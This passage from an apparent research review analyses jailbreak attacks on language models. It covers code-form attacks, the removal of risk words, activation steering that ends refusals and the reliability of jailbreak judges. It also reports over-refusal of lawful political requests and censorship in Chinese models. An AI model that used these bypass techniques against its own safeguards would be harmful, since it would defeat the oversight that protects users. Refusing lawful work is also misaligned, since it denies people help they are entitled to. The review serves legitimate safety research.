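The results for FlipAttack also show how easily a comparison between code and text can mislead when success is measured differently. In Liang and colleagues' test on AdvBench, which consists mostly of requests for text, the attack succeeded 51% of the time. In the malware test, the eight models failed to refuse it 62% of the time, but only 11% of attempts led to a working program. The attack therefore does better on malware than on text if every failure to refuse counts as a success, but its success rate on malware is only about a fifth of its rate on text if the program has to work.

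Running the code is also an imperfect test. Malware that waits an hour before it acts, needs a remote server or runs until someone stops it could fail this test and still be dangerous. A program with one trivial error also counts as a failure, although a competent programmer might fix it in a minute. The 53 successes on o4-mini are therefore probably a lower limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues also give no figures in this comparison for the original requests without an attack, so nobody can work out how much each attack helped.

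### How far to trust the judges

A comparison between code and text needs a judge for at least the text. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against human readers on 100 answers, and it agreed with them on 87% about whether the answer was harmful and on 85% about whether the code did what the request asked. The errors matter little if they fall equally on plain and attacked requests, but if the odd answers that jailbreaks produce mislead the judge more easily, errors on 13% of answers could account for all of PAIR's 11-point gain.

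Ouyang and colleagues manually checked 91 answers that their judge had counted as successes. In 15 of them, the program didn't do what the request asked. One supposed trojan only opened a calculator or a text editor. When they asked the judge to separate these 15 from the other 76, it agreed with the human readers on 94.5% of the answers, but a judge that approved all 91 would have agreed on 83.5%. The human readers also only read the code, and a person can easily miss a mistake that stops a program from running.

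The broadest check, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), compares six commonly used judging methods on answers that people had already labelled. One of its two collections contains 330 GPT-4o mini answers to eight attacks, including CodeAttack, CodeChameleon and PAIR. None is an explicit refusal, but the human labellers counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. Counting every non-refusal as a success would overstate the number of successes in this collection by a factor of 4.5. Text answers therefore have the same problem that researchers find when they run malware.

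The best method, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer addresses each one. It agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of these answers and counted 3.9% of the failed ones as successes. The method used by *JailbreakBench*, which has a model give a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5%. Only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were actually successful.

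Mu's figures imply that the *JailbreakBench* method called about 85 answers successful, of which about 55 were, and missed about 18 other successes. Its estimate of the overall success rate would then be 26%, close to the 22% in the human labels, because the 30 false positives and 18 missed successes partly cancel. They may not cancel for each attack separately. If most of the false positives came from code-form attacks and most of the missed successes from conversational ones, the method would make code look more dangerous than it is while getting the average nearly right.

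JADES may not keep its lead on other material, because both collections are fairly small and in English. The JADES team built the collection of 400 answers, but JADES also did best on the 330 from a competing team, so being tested on its own team's data can't be the only reason for its lead. Mu's comparison did not involve running any code, so it doesn't show how well any of the six can tell working malware from broken malware.

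Researchers comparing attacks on code and on text should use the same judge for both kinds of output, rather than the best available measure for each, and report the results of running the code separately. Suppose an attack gets past refusal equally often for both, but researchers evaluate programs by running them and letters by having a judge read them. If the figures for o4-mini are typical, the attack would seem to work half as well on code.

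### The missing experiment

Published tests that reuse a malware attack unchanged on ordinary text are hard to find, and none of these studies contains one. Part of the reason may be that many code attacks can't be reused unchanged. CodeSpear, for example, allows the model to write only code, so the model could produce a letter only inside a program, which would make it a code-form attack. CodeJailbreaker also ends with a demand for code, which an attacker who wants a letter in plain text would have to remove.

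Researchers can test the parts of an attack that still apply when the requested output is text, such as placing the harmful purpose in background material or falsely claiming authority. They would choose the attack using only malware requests, then keep it unchanged for the text requests. If they adjusted it after seeing results on text, they would be measuring how well they can design text attacks rather than whether the attack transfers.

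The requests should come in pairs on the same subject. One member of a pair might ask for a program that sends fraudulent messages, and the other for a fraudulent message. The model would receive each request with and without the attack, with equal numbers of attempts, which gives four success rates. Let p be the rate for plain requests and a the rate with the attack. The gains are

G(code) = a(code) − p(code)

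G(text) = a(text) − p(text)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack raises the success rate on malware requests from 20% to 60% and on text requests from 10% to 35%. The gains are 40 and 25 percentage points, so five eighths of the effect transferred to text.

The number of pairs matters more than one might think, because the result is a difference between two differences and each of the four rates adds its own error. If the four outcomes for a pair were independent, the standard error with n pairs would be

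√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.9) / n]

With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 6 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 12 points either way. That is just small enough to detect the 15-point difference in the example. With 80 pairs, the number of requests in Cheng and colleagues' study, the margin would be almost 19 points and the difference could easily be noise. Outcomes on the same subject probably vary together, which would narrow the margin somewhat.

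Shared refusal predicts similar gains for code and text, while mismatched generalization predicts a gain close to zero for text. If the gains depend mainly on topic and policy, they should differ much more between pairs than within them.

A fifth condition, in which the model receives the same request for text presented as a programming task, would help separate the two kinds of evidence in the top right cell. If an attack fails to get the letter in conversation but succeeds when the same letter is requested in code form, that would be strong evidence for mismatched generalization, because the subject, the requested wording and the model would all be the same.

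## Whether form or wording makes refusal fail

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide to whether attacks transfer is why they succeed on malware requests. If they succeed because the request looks like programming work, they should stop working on natural-language requests, as mismatched generalization predicts. If they succeed because the request no longer contains warning words, such as the name of a type of malware, they could transfer, since an attacker can also leave warning words out of a request for a threatening letter.

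Most code-form attacks change form and wording together, so their success rates can't separate the two causes.

### Malware requests with and without risk words

Chen and colleagues, whose SpecCloak attack produced working malware in 29% of attempts, also tested the effects of form and wording separately. They took 104 malware requests from RedCode-Gen, 13 from each of its eight categories, and wrote four versions of each. Two were plain requests, and two were engineering specifications, which tell programmers what a system must do. One version of each kind kept the explicit risk words and the other left them out. The table shows how often five small open-weight models refused.

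| Model | Plain, words kept | Plain, words removed | Specification, words kept | Specification, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 55% | 9% | 7% |

On average, removing the risk words lowered refusal of plain requests from 94% to 50%. Turning the request into a specification lowered it to 2%, even when the risk words remained. Wording matters, but on these models the specification mattered more. The experiment can't show whether wording still matters inside a specification, because refusal was already too low for removing the words to reduce it much.

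The specification changes the form of the request in several ways at once. It gives the model a role, makes the request longer, adds technical detail and requires code as the only output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. The specification also describes harmful operations in neutral technical terms, so even a version that kept the listed risk words may have sounded less alarming than the plain request. Part of the apparent effect of form could therefore come from wording.

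Mistral refused none of the 104 specifications without risk words, but 53 of its answers were gibberish. On Qwen3, the refusal rates understate the effect of the specifications. The model didn't refuse 65 of the plain requests without risk words, but an automatic classifier labelled only about 21 of the answers as carrying out the request. With specifications, the number labelled this way rose to 92.

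A later test in the same paper makes form look less important. Chen and colleagues tested the SpecCloak attack with parts removed on four other models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra. With neither the specification template nor the automatic revision of prompts, the models refused 5 to 28 of 160 requests. With both, they refused 1 to 46, and o4-mini refused more often than it did without them. The template therefore can't be the main reason these models refused so rarely, although the full attack produced more working malware. The stripped-down version presumably still reworded the requests, which would suggest that wording lowers refusal.

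### The shift towards code output

Chen and colleagues suggest that a specification puts a model into a code-writing mode in which it is less likely to refuse. To look for this mode, they computed a direction for code output from harmless tasks, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. They gave each model the same harmless functions with instructions to write, copy, explain or review them. Writing and copying call for code, while explaining and reviewing call for prose. If h is the average activation for each instruction, the direction is

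u = ½(h(write) + h(copy) − h(explain) − h(review)),

rescaled to length 1. The average activations separated the four instructions well. On new tasks with new phrasing, they identified the right instruction 90% to 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the malware requests and this code-output direction. Similarity increased in all five models when the request became a specification, by 0.12 to 0.49 with the risk words kept and by 0.12 to 0.51 with them removed.

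In a control on 16 harmless tasks, asking for code without an explanation raised the measure by 0.17 to 0.49, whereas setting out the request as fields in a document changed it by at most 0.025. Asking only for code could therefore account for most of the shift in the main experiment. That would limit transfer, because someone who wants a letter in plain text can't make the same request.

The two changes also affected a request's overall position among the activations differently. Removing risk words from plain requests moved them closer to harmless requests in every model. Without risk words, specifications were farther from harmless requests than plain requests were, even when the harmless requests were also specifications. Removing risk words may make a request look harmless to the model, while a specification seems to work in some other way. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that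 successful CodeMimicry prompts lay close to harmless code, so CodeMimicry and specifications may not work the same way.

### Changing the activations directly

A shift can accompany low refusal without causing it, so Chen and colleagues tested for a causal effect. They computed a second direction, the average difference in activations between specifications without risk words and plain requests with risk words. They then added this direction to the models' activations on plain requests they had not used to compute it.

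The reported settings eliminated all refusals on every model, between 44 and 64 per model. Between 71% and 100% of the new answers contained recognizable code. A direction computed from specifications that kept the risk words also eliminated every refusal, so the effect does not depend on removing those words.

However, adding even a random direction to a model's activations can stop it from refusing by disrupting it. Chen and colleagues tried eight random directions of the same length on Llama 3. Five had no effect on its 58 refusals, but the other three ended 1, 16 and 53 of them. On Qwen3, a random direction ended 42 of 63 refusals, and 38 of the model's 64 answers were gibberish. Doubling the strength of the main direction ended all 63 refusals, but every answer was gibberish.

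Disruption can also make a model start refusing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. Replacing the model's full internal state restored refusal every time, but so did a control that used the state from a harmless request. Restoring only the direction for harm had a smaller effect, increasing refusal by 34 and 17 percentage points more than random directions did in the two models.

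Disruption alone is unlikely to explain Chen and colleagues' main result, since a broken model would rarely produce code so consistently. But the intervention worked differently across models. The researchers removed the part of their direction that lay along the difference between plain malware requests and harmless ones, a difference that should resemble a refusal direction. The remaining part still ended all refusals on Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral and about 97% on Qwen3, but only 33% on Llama 3 and none on Llama 2. On the Llama models, the intervention apparently worked largely by reducing something like the refusal signal.

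Chen and colleagues draw two incompatible conclusions from these experiments. In their analysis, they say they have not established that the code-output direction is a causal mediator, because the direction they measured was not the one they added. In the paper's conclusion, they say causal evidence supports a mechanism in which the code-writing mode blocks the model's response to harmful intent. The analysis is right, because the intervention shows that adding the difference between two kinds of prompt can end refusal, but that difference includes everything that changed between them. A more direct test would remove the code-output direction while the model reads a specification and check whether refusal returns.

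### The text around a code attack

CodeMimicry adds fixed text in ordinary English to its unfinished program. Liang and colleagues tested variations of that text on GPT-4o to see how much the attack's success depended on it.

| Text supplied with the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full original text | 90% |
| Same content, reworded | 72% |
| Short request to complete the code | 40% |
| No text, only the program | 36% |
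| Original text without the part that discourages refusal | 32% |

Removing the part of the English text that discourages refusal lowered the attack's success rate by 58 points, to 32%. Removing all of the English text lowered it to 36%. If the test used the same 50 requests as the main experiment, these two results differ by only two requests. The part that discourages refusal is unrelated to code. It relies on what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and an attacker could add it to a request for text.

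The program alone still succeeded 36% of the time, close to PAIR's 32% on the same model. But the program also contains natural language, in comments that explain what its parts do. Liang and colleagues report that filtering out comments substantially lowered the success of CodeMimicry and other code attacks. The comments may make the task seem innocent to the model. They may also specify what it should write, in which case filtering them out removes the request itself.

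The choice of programming language made almost no difference. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time in Python, Julia, Go and Java. Any effect of code form therefore doesn't depend on the details of the syntax.

### Warning words in plain-text requests

Rewording can defeat refusal without any code. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) noticed that AdvBench and HarmBench requests repeat openly criminal phrases far more often than real attackers would. They had GPT-5.1 remove these phrases from the requests while keeping the harmful aim, then tried both versions on ten models.

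Rewriting the requests raised the average attack success rate from 3.86% to 87.54% on 207 AdvBench requests and from 10.55% to 79.10% on 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o complied with none of the original AdvBench requests and 81% of the rewritten ones, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with 2% and 83%. The researchers had removed near-duplicates from AdvBench. If code requests still made up a quarter of the reduced set, average success on the other requests must have been at least 83%.

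Golchin and Wetter attribute the increase to the missing warning words, but they also moved many requests from the real world into an invented setting, such as a game. A model might answer because it treats the request as fiction, which would make the attack closer to role play than to neutral wording. GPT-5.1 was also the judge. It had to decide whether advice about an invented setting would be useful in the real world, which is harder than recognizing an openly harmful answer.

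For the same reason, their results don't show that text is easier to attack than code. The models still refused half of the plain malware requests after Chen and colleagues removed the risk words, but those requests kept their original setting.

An experiment on excessive refusal helps explain why wording has such a large effect. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests from a safety training set and removed the harm while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then took a Llama 3 model that had no safeguards and trained it to refuse the original harmful requests, with some harmless examples mixed in.

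The trained model refused 71% of the harmless versions, up from 4% before training. When the researchers reworded these requests in three steps, each further from the training examples, the refusal rates were 71%, 64% and 45%. The model had learned to refuse partly because of innocent phrases that happened to appear in harmful requests. Such refusal should fail when attackers avoid familiar phrases, whatever kind of output they want.

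However, similar wording can't explain everything Xue and colleagues found. In another test, the same kind of training raised refusal of harmless database-query requests from 0.8% to 99.1%, although these requests presumably share little wording with ones about burglary or fraud. The training was crude, and it made a model that had lost its safeguards refuse most things. Still, the result shows that refusal can spread well beyond the phrases in the training examples.

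### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A model that answers a harmful request might have failed to recognize the harm, or might have recognized it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied this distinction in two Llama models and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that end the user's message.

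At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered resembled those it refused, but after the markers they resembled harmless requests that it answered. The model seemed to detect harm at the first position and select an answer or a refusal by the second.

To check that harm and refusal were different signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Strengthening the harm direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as if the instruction were harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is better evidence than the difference in activations alone, because the two directions affected the model's answers differently.

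They then used the harm signal to classify prompts that had jailbroken each model. When the attack put the request inside a prepared text, the signal marked every prompt as harmful on both Llama models, but only 54% on Qwen2. When the attack reworded the request to persuade the model, it marked 42% and 65% as harmful on the Llama models and 75% on Qwen2. Prepared texts therefore seem to work on the Llama models mainly by suppressing refusal, while persuasion often hides the harm.

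*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included a code-form attack, CodeAttack, in a similar analysis of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before the model began to answer, successful persona prompts had a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. PAIR's rewritten requests had a weak harm signal. CodeAttack weakened both signals, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

This fits the idea that models don't recognize harm when it appears in code. But Chua and colleagues computed the harm direction from ordinary AdvBench requests, so it may be a poor measure of harm in code even if the model recognizes that harm in some other way. The PAIR results are also odd, because the refusal signal was active in prompts that the model answered. The harm signal returned only after the model had begun to comply, strongly for the persona and PAIR attacks and moderately for CodeAttack.

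Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested role play with closer controls. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammar and output format. Let r be the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests when they are plain, and δ the same difference when they are inside a role-play prompt. The share of the original difference that survives role play is

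ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

For example, if r is (4, 3) and δ is (2, 1), ρ is 11/25, or 0.44. In successful attacks, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened just before the answer began. Adding back what was lost there restored refusal, so at least part of the change helped cause the model to comply.

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided the role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that did little alone could have a large effect when the others were present. The same may be true of the role, length and output demands in an engineering specification, so testing each alone might miss its effect in combination.

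### Predictions for text requests

If programming form causes refusal to fail, an attacker who obtains spyware through a specification should gain little by reusing the specification's wording in a plain request for a threatening letter. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models refused 50% of plain requests without risk words and about 1% of specifications without them. This suggests, roughly, that most of the specification's advantage would disappear along with the form. The estimate assumes that models respond to requests for letters as they do to requests for malware, which the experiment did not test.

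If missing warning words cause the failure, the method should carry over to natural-language requests, but the attacker has to reword each one. Leaving out the name of a type of malware, for example, would not disguise a request for a letter that contains an explicit threat. Success may also depend on the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differ between categories of harm, so wording that hides one category may not hide another.

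An attack that weakens refusal but leaves the harm visible has the best chance of transferring to natural-language requests. Refusal directions were more alike across categories than harm directions, which is consistent with the similarity Joad and colleagues found between hate speech and crime. The part of CodeMimicry that discourages refusal is a plausible example, but it was combined with a program when it affected GPT-4o, and it might be much less effective in a plain request.

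Testing models on an engineering specification that asks for a letter would help distinguish the remaining explanations. The specification would keep the role, length and document format but drop the demand for code as the only output. If models still refused about 2% of the time, that demand could not be what makes refusal fail. If the refusal rate rose towards the rate for plain requests, the demand would be the most likely cause.

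## Restrictions on political topics

Developers train models to refuse requests for malware and threatening letters because the output could hurt someone. They restrict political requests for more varied reasons. An attack that overcomes a political refusal might produce a fake voting notice, an opinion that the model normally wouldn't give, or an accurate account of a massacre. A single attack success rate for "political content" would count all three as successes.

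### What a bypass means

As with other safety rules, an attack bypasses a provider's rule on campaigning or election deception only if the output breaks that rule, for example by giving voters a false polling date. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered every question about campaigning without a jailbreak, so the attacks had no refusals to bypass.

Some models also decline to give political opinions. Developers rarely publish the training data behind this behaviour, but those of Tulu 3, an open model, did. Its safety data covers 36 topics, including subjective questions and questions about the model's own preferences, according to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025). If an attack gets a model to name the party it would vote for, the model produces a sentence anyone could have written, and the attack may have determined the answer. Reluctance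 to give political opinions may be partly separate from refusal of harmful requests. When Joad and colleagues removed Gemma's safety direction, the model stopped refusing requests for hate speech but still refused some questions that treated it as human.

State-required censorship often withholds true answers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS, a European research institute that studies Asia. A bypass of these restrictions should count as successful only if it gives the user accurate information, because a model that doesn't refuse could still repeat the government's position or invent something.

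*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes distinguishing censorship from safety by removing the political content from a request and checking whether the model refuses less often. This works only if the edit leaves any real harm in the request.

### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and seven of the nine models date from that year.

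When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. (CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.)

The two groups differ less clearly in how often they give false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan's rate was only 8.32%. If that figure is a share of all responses, including refusals, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan actually gave were completely inaccurate. The automatic accuracy check agreed with human readers only 83% of the time, so small differences are unreliable. Some errors were extreme, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

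Pan and Xu considered whether training data or commercial priorities could explain the gap in refusals. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made much less difference than the country of origin. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions about politics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. These findings are consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish this, since ChatGLM's low rate, for instance, could also be due to its academic origins.

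American models also show some of these patterns. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports a finding by Meta's Oversight Board about models from four American companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked to criticize a government, these models refused more than twice as often if its country restricts political speech.

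### Changing only the country

In a more controlled comparison in September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten models on 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). The requests form 72 groups of three, and those in each group differ only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

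| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models were DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Kimi, for example, offered a framework for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities, a difference that general caution about politics can't explain.

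The requests also varied in whether they asked for help organizing other people or only expressing a view, and in whether they supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organize and 33% of requests to express a view. Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 54% of those to organize and 24% of those to express a view. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors suppressed posts that could lead to collective action more than posts that only criticized the government. But the models were less selective than that comparison suggests, since they also refused 42% of requests to express opposition.

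The models could tell the two kinds of request apart. When Liu and colleagues asked the same four models to classify the requests, three always did so, and those three recognized criticism that involved no organizing 95% of the time.

The American models' results complicate this explanation, because nearly all of their refusals concerned organizing people in China, even though no Chinese regulator approves these models for release. They may have refused because organizing a petition in Beijing could endanger the user. The same concern could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but it is unlikely to explain a rate nearly four times as high.

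Refusal rates also understate how much models withhold. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests were deflections, such as directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

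Despite these differences, Liu and colleagues could not show that Chinese models as a group restrict politics more than other sensitive subjects. They compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 AdvBench requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests, but when they randomly reassigned the models to countries, the gap widened by at least that much 24% of the time. The widening disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

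### Censorship without a refusal

DeepSeek-R1 is the most closely studied case. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They kept only prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of these prompts. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship.

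Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so its 100% rate in English doesn't show how often it censors other questions on these topics. They also had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 categories, and R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. Translating the original prompts lowered the rate to 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, which suggests that the restriction carries over between languages but weakens in some of them.

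Two other Chinese models censored the same prompts far less. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4% of them, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030. The comparison favours these two models, because prompts chosen to detect censorship in R1 may miss subjects that the other models censor more. QwQ was also much stricter on its official website than when the researchers ran it themselves, so an attack that works on the downloaded model may fail on the website.

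The most interesting result for transfer is that R1's restrictions depended on the task as well as the topic. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. Mismatched generalization would explain this if DeepSeek's training covered questions but not other tasks. Or DeepSeek may have meant to restrict only what R1 says for itself, not what it does with text a user supplies.

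A developer who trains a model to censor one political subject could unintentionally change its behavior on many others, even with only a few censored examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a Qwen model. The trained model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, as well as more questions on other political subjects. It also skipped its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions.

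### Whether political refusal has its own mechanism

If political refusal and refusal of dangerous requests use the same mechanism, an attack on one should often work on the other. Rager and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both refused similar requests about illegal activities, but the DeepSeek version also refused to discuss many topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The further training must therefore have added the political refusals.

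In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three smaller models trained on R1's outputs, using 513 harmful requests and 1,455 politically sensitive ones. When the models refused, they often ended their reasoning as soon as it began.

| Size of model | Harmful requests refused | Share of those refusals without reasoning | Political requests refused | Share of those refusals without reasoning |
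|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7% | 15% | 25% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 23% | 19% | 32% | 97% |
| 32 billion | 26% | 10% | 44% | 95% |

Almost every political refusal came without reasoning, while most refusals of harmful requests followed some reasoning. This is good evidence that the models reach the two kinds of refusal differently. But the missing reasoning may be more a result of whatever triggers the political refusals than their cause. When Rager and colleagues made the 70B model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three.

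Naseh and colleagues found censorship on at most 0.3% of their prompts, a very different result for the same family of models. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Cyberey and Evans used a public collection of prompts about China, and Naseh and colleagues criticize what appears to be the same collection because many of its prompts are themselves harmful. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them. Some of the "political" refusals in the table may therefore be ordinary safety refusals. But that can't explain why the models so rarely reasoned before these refusals, since they did reason before refusing most of the other harmful requests.

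Another approach is to weaken political refusal and test whether safety refusal remains. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that changing a model's activations reduced its political refusals while it continued to refuse harmful requests. So the two can be separated, at least in that model. Both could still depend on the same refusal process if the model detects political and dangerous requests separately and the intervention affected only the political detector.

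Some evidence suggests that political refusals share a final step with ordinary refusals. In an example from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a model wrote a persuasive essay on lowering the voting age, but after researchers strengthened its refusal direction, it declined, calling the topic unethical. It also refused to explain a machine-learning algorithm, so the example shows only that the direction can block political requests along with unrelated requests. A better test would be to remove the ordinary refusal direction from a censored model and check whether it still avoids questions about Tiananmen Square.

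### What remains in the model

Censored models often still have the information they withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about censored subjects and checked their answers against facts from an uncensored model. The Qwen models sometimes answered correctly without any intervention, and several methods made their answers more truthful. When asked to classify their own responses as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

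Cyberey and Evans reached a similar conclusion by changing activations. They computed a direction for skipped reasoning and steered the 7B model away from it, and the model then listed reasons why Tiananmen Square is a taboo subject. Their Taiwan example is harder to interpret. As they steered more strongly, the model's answer changed from the One-China position to acknowledging a dispute, and then to calling Taiwan an independent nation. On a contested political question, the answer at any one steering strength can't be treated as the model's "real" view.

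Naseh and colleagues tested an attack that restored both reasoning and a full answer on 97.86% of their 10,030 prompts. They compared the results with those of R1 1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had trained further to remove the censorship. R1 1776 showed no censorship on any of the prompts, but on a sample of 600, one judge model rated the original R1's answers more accurate 62.5% of the time, and another did so 58% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

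These judgements are only relative, so they don't measure how many of either model's answers were true. They do suggest that removing a refusal doesn't necessarily restore accurate information. A model trained to answer every question about Chinese dissidents may invent details it doesn't know.

Rager and colleagues tested a 70B version of R1 1776 after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The full-precision model refused none of the political topics they examined, but the quantized one refused ten groups of them. Perplexity's extra training had apparently not removed the refusals completely, since small changes to the weights brought them back. Perplexity had been serving a quantized version to customers and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

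### Political terms in coding requests

Political restrictions can also affect requests for programs that have nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 harmless programming tasks. The researchers varied only the model's general instructions, using 121 descriptions of who the code was for or where they were based. They ran each combination of task and description five times, which produced 30,250 responses. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results.

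R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before refusing, R1 often reasoned through a detailed plan for the program and sometimes noted that the group was sensitive. On the political questions above, the censored models usually skipped reasoning, so the same restriction may work differently when the request is for code.

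The security finding has received more attention but is less certain. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of responses when the instructions contained no extra description, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Each description had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline had the same number of responses, the difference is about 20 programs. That would be statistically significant in a single comparison, but with 120 descriptions, chance alone should make about three look significantly worse than the baseline. However, CrowdStrike reports significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is a more coherent pattern than chance would normally produce. The Tibet example also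 differs from the baseline in two ways, because it mentions both Tibet and industrial control systems.

A judge model scored the code and correctly identified vulnerable programs in 91% of a sample of 85 that a person had also scored. The 9% error rate is large compared with the 8.2-point difference, which matters if political terms influence the judge. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is risky. It found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a replication.

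CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the explanation. Training on political content may have taught R1 negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. This is the reverse of Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which training on insecure code changed what models said in conversation. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike's experiment measured only R1's outputs and so can't confirm it.

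### Election and persuasion safeguards

Current American models seem to allow most ordinary political activity. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused none of the requests set in Washington and Atlanta, including requests to organize people as well as to express political views. All of the activities were lawful, so the lack of refusals doesn't mean that the models' safeguards failed.

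Liu and colleagues tested harmful political requests using a separate set of 144 prompts about authoritarian abuses and an automated search for rewordings, with up to 64 attempts per request. The search got answers to 74.5% of the English requests that the Chinese models had first refused. Claude and Gemini had fairly high refusal rates and were much more resistant to the attack. Across all ten models, refusal rates were essentially unrelated to attack resistance. The attack results are preliminary and were coded by two AI reviewers.

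The 74.5% covers only requests that a model had already refused, so it avoids the baseline problem in many jailbreak studies. But it may make strict models look weaker than they are. If a model refuses mild requests as well as serious ones, both count toward its total, and rewording may work more easily on the mild ones. Some of the Chinese models' apparent weakness could therefore come from refusing more requests. Comparing models only on requests that all of them refuse would avoid this.

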